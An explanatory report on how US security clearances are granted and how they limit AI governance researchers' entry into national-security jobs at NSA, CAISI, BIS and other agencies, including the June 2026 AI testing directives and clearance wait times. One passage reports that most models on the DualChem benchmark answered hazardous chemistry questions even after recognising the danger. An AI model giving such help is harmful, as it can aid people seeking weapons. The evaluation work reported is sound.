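# Security clearances as a barrier to AI governance researchers entering national-security roles

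## What is a security clearance, and how is one granted?

A security clearance is a government decision that a person may see classified information up to a stated level. The United States grants clearances to civil servants, members of the armed forces, and staff of companies and universities that do classified work under contract. Many jobs that shape how the US government uses artificial intelligence (AI) in defence, intelligence and export control are open only to people who can obtain a clearance. A researcher in AI governance (the study of how laws and institutions should handle AI) may be the strongest candidate for such a job but never start it for lack of a clearance.

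One set of rules covers the whole government. The Director of National Intelligence writes them as Security Executive Agent, a role that extends well beyond the intelligence agencies, according to the *Security Executive Agent* web page of the director's office (ODNI). The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, does most of the daily work. It conducts more than 95 percent of background investigations, according to *The Personnel Vetting Process* by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, and makes 85 percent of the government's clearance decisions, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025). *The Personnel Vetting Process* is part of a toolkit for applicants that RAND, a non-profit research institute, published in June 2026. RAND wrote it for the government, so the toolkit describes the system as officials intend it to work.

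### Levels, need-to-know and sponsorship

The level of a clearance depends on how much harm a leak could do. Officials mark information Confidential if they could reasonably expect its release to damage national security, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. Most policy work involves the Secret and Top Secret levels. Job advertisements often also mention sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which requires a further approval that gives someone with a Top Secret clearance access to particular compartments of intelligence material. Walsh and colleagues point out that SCI is not a higher clearance level.

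A clearance alone does not give someone access to all information classified at that level. An adjudicator, the official who reads the investigation and decides the case, must first find the person eligible. The person then needs a job that requires classified access and a need to know the specific information, meaning that their official duties require it. An export-control analyst with a Top Secret clearance therefore has no right to read files about submarine patrols. *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) also lists a signed nondisclosure agreement and any required security briefing. If the analyst moves to a job without classified work, the clearance may become inactive, but the analyst's eligibility stays valid for a set period.

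Before a background investigation can begin, an applicant must be a US citizen and have a sponsor. The citizenship requirement excludes permanent residents, however long they have worked on American policy. The sponsor is the agency or contractor that requests the clearance because a job requires it, so people cannot apply on their own.

Because a clearance requires a sponsor, a person needs a job offer to get a clearance but also needs the clearance to do the job. Employers can get around this by making a conditional offer before vetting, which they can withdraw if the clearance is denied. The employer then holds a post open for someone who may never fill it, and the candidate plans around a job that may disappear. An employer in a hurry therefore has reason to prefer someone who already holds a clearance. A think-tank researcher who hopes to enter government in two years cannot be vetted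 in advance.

### From the offer to continuous vetting

Walsh and colleagues divide the process into six steps, though people in less sensitive jobs skip some of them. In the first step, the employer makes a conditional offer, and its human resources or security office tells the candidate what vetting the post needs and when the paperwork is due.

The second step is the questionnaire. For clearances this has long been Standard Form 86 (SF-86), which covers the applicant's life, foreign contacts, travel, finances and drug use. Some posts also require fingerprints, which the government must process before the investigation can begin. The federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) warns on the SF-86 that false or withheld answers can lead to dismissal, prosecution or a bar on federal employment. Walsh and colleagues warn that leaving out a criminal record or past drug use can do more harm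 to an application than disclosing it.

The government is replacing the SF-86, but someone seeking a first clearance at the end of 2026 should still expect to fill it out. The White House budget office approved its successor, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire (PVQ), in November 2023, according to Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86?* (2024). The PVQ merges the SF-86 with the questionnaires for less sensitive jobs and treats marijuana, mental health and foreign connections differently. DCSA offered it to 2,500 users in late February 2026, but only for the five-year updates that people already in the system must file, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). People completed just over 300 PVQs from April to June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress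 Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that runs vetting reform. The council aims to use the form for every kind of case by September 2027.

In the third step, the agency reads the questionnaire and runs quick database checks on credit, identity, citizenship and criminal records. Based on these, some agencies let the person start work or grant an interim clearance, which they can withdraw at any time. Other agencies never do this, so the lack of an interim clearance is not a sign that the full clearance will be refused.

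The fourth step is the background investigation. An investigator checks the questionnaire answers against records, contacts references and other people who know the applicant, and interviews the applicant if the level of vetting requires it. The interview is formally for gathering facts, including facts in the applicant's favour, though candidates tend to imagine it as an exam. Investigators have no say in the decision. Much of the interview goes over the questionnaire again, with more time spent on gaps and discrepancies.

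The completed file then goes to an adjudicator, who decides eligibility in the fifth step. Walsh and colleagues note that most agencies do not use a polygraph, but that certain intelligence and law enforcement agencies require one for specific posts, sometimes with a medical or psychological examination. The CIA, the National Security Agency and the FBI are familiar examples, though the toolkit does not name them. A separate directive governs polygraphs in clearance cases. It was last revised in September 2020, according to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent* policy list. Under the general rules, an agency may not refuse someone based on an examiner's technical reading of the charts without other significant information.

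The sixth step, continuous vetting, has no end date. It replaces the fresh investigation that cleared people went through every five to ten years until recently. Automated checks now search databases on terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit and public records, plus any information specific to the agency. Cleared staff must also report certain changes and incidents, and they update the questionnaire every five years. DCSA stopped offering the old periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. Walsh and colleagues write that the entire federal workforce is now enrolled in continuous vetting, but the Performance Accountability Council put enrolment at 78 percent in the quarter to June 2026, with full enrolment due in September 2028. The council expects the remaining growth to come from posts less sensitive than those that need a clearance.

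### How an adjudicator decides

Every agency judges clearance cases by the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually known as SEAD 4 from its number in a series of directives. The 2017 text was still the current one in mid-2026: RAND's toolkit directs applicants to it, and the director's office listed no replacement. It contains 13 guidelines, each with a letter that lawyers and officials use as shorthand:

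- A: allegiance to the United States
- B: foreign influence
- C: foreign preference
- D: sexual behaviour
- E: personal conduct
- F: financial considerations
- G: alcohol consumption
- H: drug involvement and substance misuse
- I: psychological conditions
- J: criminal conduct
- K: handling protected information
- L: outside activities
- M: use of information technology

Each guideline has three parts: a short statement of the concern, a list of facts that may disqualify an applicant, and a list of mitigating conditions, which can reduce or remove the concern. Under Guideline A, for example, association with a group that advocates force to influence the government may disqualify an applicant. The association counts for less if the applicant did not know the group's unlawful aims and cut ties on learning of them, or if the involvement was brief and came from curiosity or academic interest.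 A scholar who attended an extremist group's meetings for a thesis would rely on that last condition.

Above the separate guidelines stands the whole-person concept, the rule that an adjudicator decides on everything reliable that is known about the applicant, good and bad, and not on one fact alone. SEAD 4 gives nine factors for weighing conduct:

- how serious it was
- the circumstances, including whether the person knew what was going on
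- how often and how recently it happened
- the person's age and maturity at the time
- how far participation was voluntary
- whether the person has changed since
- the motive
- whether the conduct leaves the person open to pressure or coercion
- how likely it is to happen again

Two people with the same entry on their forms can therefore get different clearance decisions. Walsh and colleagues stress that very few past events disqualify anyone automatically.

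That reassurance is accurate, but the same directive also contains a rule that works against the applicant. An agency may grant eligibility only where the evidence shows that doing so is "clearly consistent" with the interests of the United States, and "any doubt shall be resolved in favor of the national security". Unlike a defendant in a criminal trial, an applicant does not get the benefit of reasonable doubt, and the government can refuse a clearance without showing that the applicant has done anything wrong. Concerns under a single guideline can be enough for refusal, and an agency may stop an investigation early if it finds something sufficiently serious. The rule probably most disadvantages people whose lives are hard to check, since whatever an investigator cannot establish remains a doubt.

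Adjudicators have options between approval and refusal. If a concern would justify refusal but the agency can manage the specific risk, the adjudicator may recommend approval with a recorded exception. If the concern would not justify refusal, the adjudicator may approve with a warning that the person could lose the clearance after a similar incident.

Agencies apply the same guidelines but weigh them against their own missions, so their tolerance for risk differs. Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that one agency may accept an issue that another will not, so a refusal at an intelligence agency does not settle what a different department would have decided.

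### Suitability, fitness and public trust

People new to federal hiring often confuse the clearance with other checks that happen at the same time. The government must decide that everyone who works for it, cleared or not, has the right character and conduct for the work. This decision is called a suitability determination for the competitive service, which makes up the majority of federal posts, and a fitness determination for contractors, military personnel and posts outside the standard competitive process, including intelligence roles. Public trust positions involve no classified information, but misconduct in them could do real harm to government operations or public confidence. Agencies vet people for these positions as part of the suitability or fitness decision.

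The difference matters for anyone with ties abroad. The suitability factors that Walsh and colleagues list include misconduct at work, crime, dishonesty, violence, false statements in the application, alcohol and illegal drugs. None of them concerns foreign relatives, contacts or travel, which two of the 13 clearance guidelines cover. A researcher with close family overseas may therefore get a public trust post easily but face months of questions when applying for a clearance.

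The suitability rules for federal employees changed in 2026, and news coverage of the change could mislead clearance applicants. Since 30 July, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has been able to act against employees for conduct after their appointment. Previously, it could do so only over falsification in the hiring process. OPM's *Implementation Guide* (2026) tells agencies not to use this new power for clearance matters, which are handled separately under Executive Order 12968, the 1995 order on access to classified information. The same incident can still raise both suitability and clearance concerns, and a person can pass one review and fail the other.

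### After an unfavourable decision

Formal refusals are uncommon. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's minutes, Perry Russell-Hunter, director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), told a government advisory committee in March 2026 that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. The process for the remaining cases depends on who employs the person.

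Contractors have the strongest protection. Their cases follow the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), a directive that now incorporates the 2017 guidelines. The department first sends the applicant a statement of reasons, which lists the guidelines at issue and the supporting facts. The applicant replies in writing and can ask for either a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) or a decision based only on the written record. Either side can then appeal the judge's decision to DOHA's Appeal Board. In DOHA's *ISCR Case No. 25-00026* (2026), the department issued its statement of reasons on 27 March 2025, citing sexual behaviour, criminal conduct and personal conduct, and the Appeal Board ruled on 26 February 2026, so the dispute continued for eleven months after the investigation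 had finished.

DOHA's lawyers also review statements of reasons. Over the year before the March meeting, they examined 1,024 and rejected 90, about one in eleven, as factually or legally inaccurate.

Civil servants and soldiers have fewer protections than contractors when contesting a refusal. Russell-Hunter said the department was still working to extend to them the on-the-record protections that contractors have had for 65 years. Under Executive Order 12968, they get at least a written explanation, a chance to reply, and an appeal to a panel within the agency. A researcher who joins a defence contractor may therefore be better able to contest a refusal than one who joins the department itself.

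These rights apply only when an agency makes a decision, and some candidacies end before that. Under ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, agencies must stop investigating a person who is no longer seeking the work, and in most cases they must stop adjudication too. A candidate who gives up waiting and takes another job therefore has no refusal on record and nothing to appeal. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified people have abandoned government work to avoid the vetting process, but it gives no number.

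People who are denied a clearance have little recourse outside the executive branch. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his labourer's job at a submarine refit facility in Bremerton, Washington, after the Navy denied him a clearance. Justice Blackmun's opinion for the Supreme Court addressed the narrow question of whether the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, could review the substance of a clearance denial. The Court held that it could not. It added that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance", a passage the Tenth Circuit quoted in *Hill v. Department of Air Force* (1988).

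Judges have since applied the ruling well beyond its original facts. Fisher (2009) argued in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, that the case began as a dispute over what Congress had intended, and that officials wrongly cite it to support broad and even unchecked presidential power. The federal appeals court in Washington took the broader view in *Lee v. Garland* (2024), holding that *Egan* bars even constitutional challenges to an adverse clearance decision (Notice & Comment, *D.C. Circuit Review*). The plaintiff, an FBI employee, had lost his clearance after a failed polygraph and then his job, and he sued over race, national origin and protected speech. SEAD 4 forbids discrimination by national origin, but after *Lee* an applicant who suspects it can complain to almost no one except the government itself.

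The limits of *Egan* are still in dispute. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit called it a "nonjurisdictional limit" on review, a technical softening that did not help the former Homeland Security employee who had sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026). The case of Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers, is more promising for applicants. The Trump administration revoked his clearance without any individual process, and a district judge blocked the revocation in December 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, the judge reasoned that courts may examine the procedure the government used but may not second-guess its prediction about a security risk. The appeals court heard argument on 14 May 2026, according to the Knight Institute, which filed a brief supporting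 Zaid, and it had not ruled by June. Even if Zaid wins on that reasoning, the ruling would do little for a first-time applicant who receives the full process and is then judged too great a risk.

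## Which AI governance jobs require a clearance?

Some AI governance researchers test whether a model can help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. Others work out how export controls could keep advanced chips from a foreign military, write rules for autonomous weapons, or draft technical standards and legislation. Much of this work requires only public material, but a job requires a clearance when it draws on intelligence reports or when officials classify its results.

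Some employers sponsor a clearance for the candidate they choose, while others consider only applicants who already hold one. For someone entering government from outside, this difference often matters more than the clearance level.

The table gives the usual clearance requirement at the main employers, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and two parts of the Commerce Department: the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models. Job notices and recruiting guidance support the entries for NSA and CAISI. The other entries rest on long-standing practice and each agency's duties, so the notice for a particular post is a better guide. TS/SCI means a Top Secret clearance with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI).

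| Employer | Usual requirement | When the person needs it |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | TS/SCI and a polygraph | Before the first day |
| CIA | TS/SCI and a polygraph | Before the first day |
| ODNI | TS/SCI | Normally before the first day |
| Department of War (Defense) policy and AI offices | Secret or Top Secret, often with SCI | Normally before the first day, sometimes on an interim clearance |
| Energy Department and laboratories | None for open research; the department's own L or Q clearance for classified work | Before classified work begins |
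| CAISI | None listed for several technical posts; TS/SCI for some cyber, chemical and biological posts | At application, where the notice requires it |
| BIS | Depends on the post; highest for analysts who use intelligence | Before classified work begins |
| State Department | Top Secret for diplomats; Secret or Top Secret for most civil servants in security policy | Normally before the first day |
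| Treasury | Depends on the post; necessary for work on classified AI tests | Before classified work begins |
| White House | TS/SCI for most national security and cyber staff | Normally before the first day, sometimes on an interim clearance |
| Congress | None for members; up to TS/SCI for some aides | Before classified briefings |

### The June 2026 directives

Under two White House directives from June 2026, an important part of AI testing requires a security clearance. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave the Treasury, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark to measure how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier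 model".

The NSA director decides which models meet that description, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licences for new models.

The order does not explain why the benchmark is classified. It is likely because the best test questions draw on software flaws and hacking techniques that the government wants to keep secret. The government may also want to keep the questions out of developers' training data, but a private, unclassified test would do that.

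A researcher without a clearance cannot write the questions, see the threshold or check the director's decision against the scores. The agencies may share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the agencies decide how much to share.

Three days later came the second directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. It gave NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI systems "at appropriate classification levels". Two White House officials review the methods before publication "where appropriate", so some may become public. The memorandum also provided for a classified annex by early September. A researcher who specialises in evaluation methods could therefore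 be unable to see some of the government's own methods without a clearance.

Outsiders have also been unable to read the voluntary framework for developers, although the order describes only the benchmark as classified. The White House met its 1 August deadline but would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not released the framework on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By then federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

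### NSA and CAISI

NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks. Its AI Security Center does the work closest to AI governance. Under NSPM-11, the centre helps run voluntary partnerships with AI companies. These can include joint exercises in attacking AI systems, help with vetting company staff, and defences against distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. The centre also works with CAISI on evaluations, according to *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide from Horizon, which places technologists in government.

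NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not name any company that had provided an unreleased model or confirm that the voluntary programme was fully running. The White House had told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models. Anyone can download and modify these models, so researchers can test them without NSA's help or a clearance.

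Jobs at NSA require a TS/SCI clearance, a polygraph and a background investigation, according to Jones in *NSA Jobs*, a guide on a recruiting site. The agency's notice for polygraph examiners confirms that it uses polygraphs in deciding TS/SCI access. NSA is recruiting mathematicians with experience in machine-learning security and AI engineers who test systems against intelligence needs.

Yet NSA is easier to enter than some civilian offices in one respect, because it vets people as part of hiring. A new computer science graduate can qualify for the engineering post with no experience, according to the notice on USAJOBS, the federal jobs site.

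CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. By late October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Many of its job notices still use the old name.

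According to a CAISI job notice, a specialist who evaluates models' ability to carry out cyberattacks "must possess a current TS/SCI clearance" because the duties need immediate access to classified intelligence. The person who leads evaluations of chemical and biological risks must also have a current TS/SCI clearance, according to another CAISI notice.

By contrast, the CAISI notice for a technical post on the Frontier Assessment team lists no clearance requirement, although the work includes evaluating American and foreign models, tracking threats to national security and briefing officials. The job requires suitability for federal employment, a drug test and a confidential financial disclosure. Job-board listings for a CAISI scientist who evaluates biological AI models and a CAISI computer scientist who writes technical guidelines also show no clearance among their main requirements.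 The subject of the work therefore does not by itself determine whether a job requires a clearance, since two people at CAISI can both work on biological risk when only one has a TS/SCI clearance.

NIST advertised the cyber post under a special authority for occupations in which it has "a severe shortage of candidates". The clearance condition worsens the shortage by excluding every expert on cyberattacks who has never done classified work. CAISI avoids waiting for an investigation, but the condition favours people from intelligence agencies, the armed forces and their contractors.

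Even posts that don't require a clearance are closed to foreign nationals. For example, NIST (2025) required US citizenship for an AI research scientist post at CAISI.

On paper, NSA and CAISI divide the work by classification. NSA's director designates covered models with the help of the classified cyber benchmark. CAISI is to "lead unclassified evaluations" of national-security risks, including cyber, biological and chemical ones, according to its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, as of late November 2026. CAISI also evaluates foreign models and manages voluntary agreements with developers. By May, these agreements covered Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

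The division is less settled than it appears on the web page. Executive Order 14409 gave CAISI no role of its own, as Axios' *AI+ Government* pointed out, and only listed NIST's director among those the lead agencies should consult. According to Horizon, OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should run the evaluations instead of NSA.

Officials also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. NIST's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so CAISI may have published at least one report after the order.

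By November CAISI had no permanent director, and two former officials said its staff had instructions to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

Another body may take over some of the work. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, adopted its charter in October. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that, under the task force's plan, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. A researcher choosing between CAISI and NSA at the end of 2026 would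 be unwise to assume that either will have the same duties in a year.

### The other agencies

Policy posts at the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, normally require a clearance. The department writes the rules for military AI, and the people who draft its directive on autonomous weapons need to know what the weapons can do and how commanders plan to use them. The directive is public, and outside scholars have long written about it. NSPM-11 required the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The policy office under the department's Under Secretary has coordinated the rules for military AI from the start, according to Horizon, while the Chief Digital and AI Office leads the adoption of AI.

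Intelligence agencies want some of the knowledge that AI governance researchers have. Under NSPM-11, the Director of National Intelligence must prioritize foreign AI, including foreign governments' AI "governance and policies" where these threaten the United States. A scholar of Chinese AI regulation would be well suited to this work but could not start it without a TS/SCI clearance. The CIA's need is partly technical. According to a CIA notice, its AI specialists build systems that help collect and interpret intelligence.

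The Energy Department issues its own clearances because of its nuclear work. The L clearance corresponds roughly to Secret and the Q clearance to Top Secret. The department oversees 17 national laboratories, and much of their AI research is open science. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design nuclear weapons and have classified facilities and deep expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Horizon considers the laboratories a plausible place for model evaluations if CAISI's role shrinks. If evaluations moved there, some testing that CAISI staff do without a clearance would probably require one.

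BIS has no task under either June directive, but it decides much of what the United States does about AI abroad. Its AI work has mainly concerned chips and the machines that make them. In June, Commerce also used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model. Such controls can affect the government too. Defense One reported that parts of NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during an export-control dispute. An engineer who drafts the technical limits in a chip rule can often work from public specifications, but an analyst who tracks smuggling usually can't rely on public information alone.

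The State Department's AI work includes a strategy, called for in NSPM-11, to share findings about foreign AI threats with allies. The department also runs Pax Silica, a coalition of countries that aims to secure the AI supply chain. Diplomats need a Top Secret clearance whatever they work on, so a Foreign Service officer who spends a year on public AI standards goes through the same vetting as one who handles intelligence.

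The Treasury, which is new to this field, co-leads the classified benchmark and runs a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Staff on the benchmark clearly need a clearance. The need varies at the clearinghouse, because banks must be able to read its warnings before they can repair their systems. CISA, the other civilian agency behind the benchmark, has lost about a third of its staff over the past year, according to Horizon. Waiting for clearances would slow down hiring their replacements.

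White House power over AI is spread among several small offices. The Office of the National Cyber Director, with a few dozen staff, reportedly led much of the drafting of the June order. The science office consults on the benchmark, and the budget office helps write the policy on AI in classified and military systems. Small offices cannot easily wait for a clearance investigation to finish, and the White House often fills posts by borrowing cleared officials from other agencies.

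Members of Congress get access to classified information because they were elected, without a background investigation, though leaders and committees control what they see. Aides need a clearance to attend classified briefings, and Congress limits how many aides in a member's own office may hold one. The intelligence and armed services committees rely heavily on cleared staff, but an aide who drafts a bill on AI companies' duties for a commerce or science committee can often do the whole job without a clearance.

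### What a clearance lets a researcher do

Suppose a company in Southeast Asia applies to BIS for a licence to import several thousand advanced AI chips. An uncleared analyst can read the application, company registers and trade records, and may find that the company is two years old and has few customers. These are warning signs, but many honest start-ups are also new and have few customers.

A cleared colleague with a need to know might also read an intercepted message in which the company's owner promises the chips to a buyer in China. The colleague can recommend refusing the licence and help investigators look for other firms the owner controls, but cannot publish the finding or test it on outside experts. The uncleared analyst may learn that the government refused the licence but not why, and so cannot judge whether the evidence was good.

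The two CAISI posts in model evaluation can be compared. The person on the Frontier Assessment team can establish what a model can do by building a test in which it tries to break into a simulated network, then recording whether it succeeded and how much help it needed.

The cleared cyber specialist at CAISI compares the same result with the methods real adversaries use. If a foreign intelligence service already had the technique, the model would help that service little, though it might help a criminal a great deal. If the technique defeats a defence the government relies on, the result becomes urgent. The specialist then briefs senior officials, while the uncleared colleague may never learn how important the result was.

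Much AI evaluation can be done without a clearance. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark developed with CAISI. FedScoop reported that it has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and that Scale tested about 30 leading models on it. The models answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. They usually answered even after identifying that a question might be dangerous.

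Scale keeps the data private so developers cannot train their models on it, but anyone can discuss the findings. The government chose chemistry as the subject, so an outside team can work on an official priority and still publish. DualChem measures how much help a model gives a novice with chemistry, but officials cannot use it to find out whether a particular group is trying to make a weapon.

### Employers outside government

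Contractors that serve the intelligence agencies often want applicants who already hold a clearance. Precision Solutions, a staffing firm, advertised for an AI researcher at Fort Meade, Maryland, where NSA is headquartered. Applicants needed an active TS/SCI clearance with a full-scope polygraph, either currently held by NSA or from the past two years. Almost everyone who qualifies has recently worked for NSA or one of its contractors.

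Two notices on ClearanceJobs, a recruiting site for cleared workers, come closer to AI governance. Both list experience in testing AI systems by attacking them, or in "AI strategy and governance". One employer requires an active TS/SCI clearance and a full-scope polygraph within 12 months of hiring. The other, which is hiring an AI security engineer, prefers an active TS/SCI clearance with a narrower counterintelligence polygraph. These notices show that some employers want clearances for such work, but not how common this is, because employers use the site to find cleared people.

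Federally funded research centres, non-profit institutes that work for agencies under long-term contracts, can sponsor their staff for clearances when a project is classified. RAND runs several. A researcher can get a first clearance at one of these centres without becoming a civil servant. An AI safety charity with no classified contract cannot sponsor its staff, however much they know about a model's dangers.

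AI companies fall between the two. Most of their researchers work on commercial products and need no clearance. The June directives give companies a reason to employ some cleared people, because NSA may want to share classified test results with them or run joint exercises. A developer with no cleared staff might learn that its model counts as "covered" but not which of the model's abilities led to that designation.

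### Influential work that needs no clearance

Think-tank researchers began to analyse the directives soon after their publication. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, two of its experts assessed NSPM-11's strengths and weaknesses and recommended next steps for Congress. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the country should rely on verifiable evidence about AI rather than faith in institutions. Within Congress, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains Executive Order 14409 to legislators, using the order's text and other public material.

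Outside experts can propose who should run the tests, what companies should disclose and which powers Congress should grant, but they cannot determine whether the classified benchmark is good. Members of Congress can demand information that think tanks cannot. In August, Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, according to ABC News. An aide without a clearance can draft such questions, but reading the answers may require one.

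Standards work is largely open because companies must be able to read a standard to follow it. NIST has tasked CAISI with writing security guidelines for AI systems and helping industry develop voluntary standards. Researchers at universities, companies and charities can join the committees that write those standards. The work is slow and attracts little attention, but a committee's definitions may later appear in contracts and laws.

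Agencies also invite public comments on many proposed rules, and anyone may send one, including a foreign national. An engineer does not need to know which smugglers BIS is watching to point out that the performance limit in a proposed chip rule misses a new chip design. Comments have less influence when an agency puts a rule into effect before asking for them, as BIS has often done with chip controls.

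## How long does a clearance take, and what does the wait cost?

A contractor's employee waits an average of 243 days, or about eight months, for a first Top Secret clearance, with 20 days to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. A first Secret clearance takes an average of 197 days, with 21 to open the case, 59 to investigate and 117 to adjudicate. DCSA presented these figures to the government's industrial security committee around September 2026, and ClearanceJobs published the breakdown.

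Other official figures are far lower, and a candidate who relies on the wrong one could resign months too early. The figures differ in whom they cover, which part of the process they measure, and whether they include the slowest tenth of cases.

| Who and what the figure covers | Period | Slowest tenth included? | Top Secret (days) | Secret (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors, whole process | Reported around September 2026 | Yes | 243 | 197 |
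| Contractors, whole process | October to December 2025 | No | 227 | 156 |
| Whole government, whole process | October to December 2025 | No | 205 | 92 |
| Whole government, whole process | January to March 2026 | No | 148 | 85 |
| DCSA cases, investigation only | End of March 2026 | No | 57 | 44 |
| DCSA cases, investigation only | April to June 2026 | Yes | 82 | 57 |

### Why the figures differ

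The government-wide averages come from the Performance Accountability Council, which projects that the Top Secret figure will stay near 146 days for April to June 2026. The fall from 205 to 148 days may be less certain than it looks. Jones pointed out in July, in *DCSA Processing Times*, that the council first published 148 and 85 as projections. The council's next report gives the same two numbers for that quarter, so either the projections were exactly right or the council has not yet replaced them with actual figures.

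Contractors wait longer than the government-wide average partly because that average also covers military recruits. William Henderson, a retired federal clearance investigator, wrote in ClearanceJobs that the council includes a very large number of them alongside contractors and civil servants. Many recruits are in their late teens and have had little time to acquire foreign contacts or debts, so their cases are probably quick. Henderson expects the Pentagon's civil servants to wait about as long as contractors. The contractor figure is therefore more useful for planning if a researcher is in their thirties and has worked abroad, even if they are joining the department itself.

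The Performance Accountability Council presented the figures of 57 and 44 days as the fastest investigation times in more than a decade, but they exclude the time it takes to open a case and decide it. For contractors, the decision now takes longer than the investigation. A Top Secret candidate is, on average, less than halfway through the process when the investigation ends.

The 57-day figure also looks less impressive beside the council's next report, which uses the same method but gives 90 days for the same quarter and 67 days for the next. The 57-day figure may have covered only the last weeks of March, since the council described it as the average reached "by the end of the quarter", but the council does not explain the change.

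### Why 243 days and 227 days cannot be compared

In March 2026, ClearanceJobs (2026) reported that DCSA's contractor cases averaged 227 days for Top Secret and 156 days for Secret in the last quarter of 2025. The 227-day average leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, while the newer 243-day average includes every case, so the 16-day difference may not reflect a longer wait for Top Secret.

A few slow cases can raise the average wait a great deal. Suppose nine people wait 200 days each and a tenth person waits 700. The fastest 90 percent wait an average of 200 days, but the average for all ten is 250. Congress established the fastest-90-percent measure in 2004, and the council began replacing it in the spring of 2026 because it hid these long cases.

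The council published both versions of the average for DCSA investigations from April to June 2026. Including every case raised the Top Secret average from 67 to 82 days and the Secret average from 49 to 57. If including every case raised the averages for the whole contractor process in the same proportion, the older averages would have been about 278 days for Top Secret and 181 for Secret. Top Secret cases would then have become faster since late 2025, and Secret cases slower. This calculation is shaky because the slowest cases may spend most of their extra time with adjudicators instead of investigators. Still, it shows that the 16-day rise is not good evidence of a longer wait.

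### How accurate are the official figures?

For several years, official figures understated how long clearances took. In *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recalculated clearance statistics from the case records of seven agencies, covering April to June 2024. Of the 42 statistics on processing times, 36 were inaccurate, 14 of them by 20 percent or more.

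Most of these errors had the same cause. DCSA removed the slowest tenth of cases separately for each phase, which made every phase look quicker. It should have removed the slowest tenth once, then timed each phase on the remaining cases. The General Services Administration appeared to adjudicate its cases in an average of 8 days, when the correct average was 14. Because of the same mistake, officials recorded the Pentagon as meeting a goal for contractors that it had missed.

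DCSA used this method from fiscal year 2020 through fiscal year 2024, and it distorted the reported timing of 95 percent of the clearances the government completed. Members of Congress and the officials in charge of vetting reform used these figures throughout.

The auditors also checked other statistics, such as the number of cleared staff and of pending cases. Of the 305 statistics they checked in all, 118 were inaccurate and 73 were incomplete, together 63 percent. Some errors were very large. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, reported 839 Top Secret decisions for contractors in one quarter, but its own records showed 142. GAO did not choose the agencies or statistics at random, so its error rates do not apply to the whole government, though the seven agencies report on more than 90 percent of people with a clearance.

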